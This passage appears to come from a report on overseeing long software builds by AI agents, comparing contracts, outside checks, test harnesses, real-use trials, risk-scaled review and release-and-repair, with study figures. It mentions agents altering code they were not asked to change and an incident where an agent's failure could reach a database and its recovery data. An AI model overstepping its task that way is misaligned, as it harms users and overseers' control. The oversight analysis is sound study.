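Like any feedback from hidden tests, the counterexamples make those tests weaker evidence, which is one reason to limit the number of rounds.

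The evidence for the whole proposal is still thin. Sion and April's experiment supports having a fresh verifier write tests and having it start before it has seen the code. The same-model verifier caught a fault 220 times, and in 213 of those cases the tests it wrote from the specification alone had caught it. But the verifiers worked directly from the specifications of three small services, and nobody wrote a contract or an assurance report. Sion and April say a study with real users is needed to find out whether such reports improve release decisions.

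### Other ways to oversee a long build

People who build software with agents disagree about where to put the most effort. The measures they favour catch different faults, and researchers have tested them on projects of very different sizes:

| Measure | Faults it is good at catching | Main cost | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and report | Requirements the builder did not test | Writing and approving the contract | Three small services, and only for the fresh verifier |
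| Outside check after each request | Mistakes that later work would build on | A reliable check for every request | Chains of 20 requests on small Python projects |
| Nearly perfect test harness | Any failure that the harness can recognise | Building the harness or finding a reference program | A C compiler of 100,000 lines |
| Trial in real use | Missing features, and features that fail together | Time, realistic work and possible harm | The rebuilt `make`, on Linux and 17 other packages |
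| Checks scaled to possible harm | The most damaging faults | Judging the possible harm beforehand | Aircraft software, which people wrote |
| Release and repair | Faults that users notice | Whatever harm occurs before the repair | 28 months of mostly small changes at one company |

Only the test harness and the trial in real use have been applied to large programs that agents built mostly by themselves. The evidence for both comes from individual projects with no comparison group.

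Carlini favours overseeing agents through the test harness. Agents that work alone will solve whatever problem the tests set, Carlini argues, so the tests have to be nearly perfect. BOBA partly supports this argument, since its agents depended heavily on a reliable outside check. But Carlini's harness had GCC as a reference, which most projects lack, and random programs still exposed basic faults in the compiler the agents built. For parts of a program that someone can specify briefly and exactly, a machine-checked proof can be a stronger check than tests.

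With a trial in real use, nobody has to think of every requirement in advance. Shafique and colleagues found the gaps in the rebuilt `make` this way. Their trial also took little effort because the packages already existed, and a failed build hurt nobody.

Trials, like random tests, often miss rare faults. If one payment in 10,000 loses its connection at the moment that causes a double charge, a trial with 1,000 payments has about a 10 percent chance of including such a payment (1 − 0.9999^1,000). So the shop also needs a test that cuts the connection at that moment.

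### Checking more where a fault would do more harm

Nobody can check everything in a large build equally well. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, deals with this by sorting software into five levels by how serious a failure would be. A failure could cause a crash at the highest level and has no effect on safety at the lowest. Sion and April explain that more serious levels require more checking and more independence between the people who build the software and those who check it.

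They suggest the same for agents. For code that decides who may read a document, a contract could require the tests to detect every fault planted in the access checks, while a few examples might be enough for code that formats text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly recommends quick reviews of routine updates and closer scrutiny of changes to logins, encryption or infrastructure. This would also reduce approval fatigue, the tendency of people who approve too many requests to stop reading them. The paper says future studies need to determine whether such rules slow programmers down and whether programmers would find ways around them.

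It is hard to tell which changes are risky. In BOBA, the first failure in a chain was most often the agent breaking something it had not been asked to change. An agent asked to tidy how prices appear on a page might also alter the amount the shop sends to the bank. It is therefore safer to decide how thoroughly to check a change by what it could affect than by what it was meant to do. The most important tests, such as those for double charges, should run after every change, however minor it seems.

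### Releasing first and repairing later

Many companies accept that some faults will reach customers and rely on fixing them quickly. The best evidence for this approach comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of changes each engineer completed. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of changes were labeled as written by AI.

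The share of changes that the company reverted, or undid, fell slightly. It should have risen if the extra code had been much worse. Meanwhile, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received reviews with written comments fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts miss a lot:

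- A steady share of a growing total still means more faults. The researchers estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while changes of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8.
- Developers revert only the faults that someone notices and traces to a particular change. With fewer people reading the code, they may notice fewer.
- Developers often write a repair instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than changes overall. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.
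- Code can work today and still be hard to maintain. Undoing a change also says nothing about how much harm it did first.

The study also covers different work from a two-week autonomous build. Half of the AI-written changes had 66 lines or fewer, so developers could usually undo one without losing much else. A new program delivered all at once may have no earlier version to return to.

Releasing software first and repairing it later is reasonable for faults that are easy to notice and reverse. A shop can correct a badly placed button in minutes and refund a double charge, but it cannot make customers' leaked addresses private again. The shop also has to keep its means of recovery out of the agent's reach. Jarmak describes an incident in which a database and its recovery data were accessible from the same place, so a single failure could affect both, and a warning in the agent's instructions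 would not have changed that.
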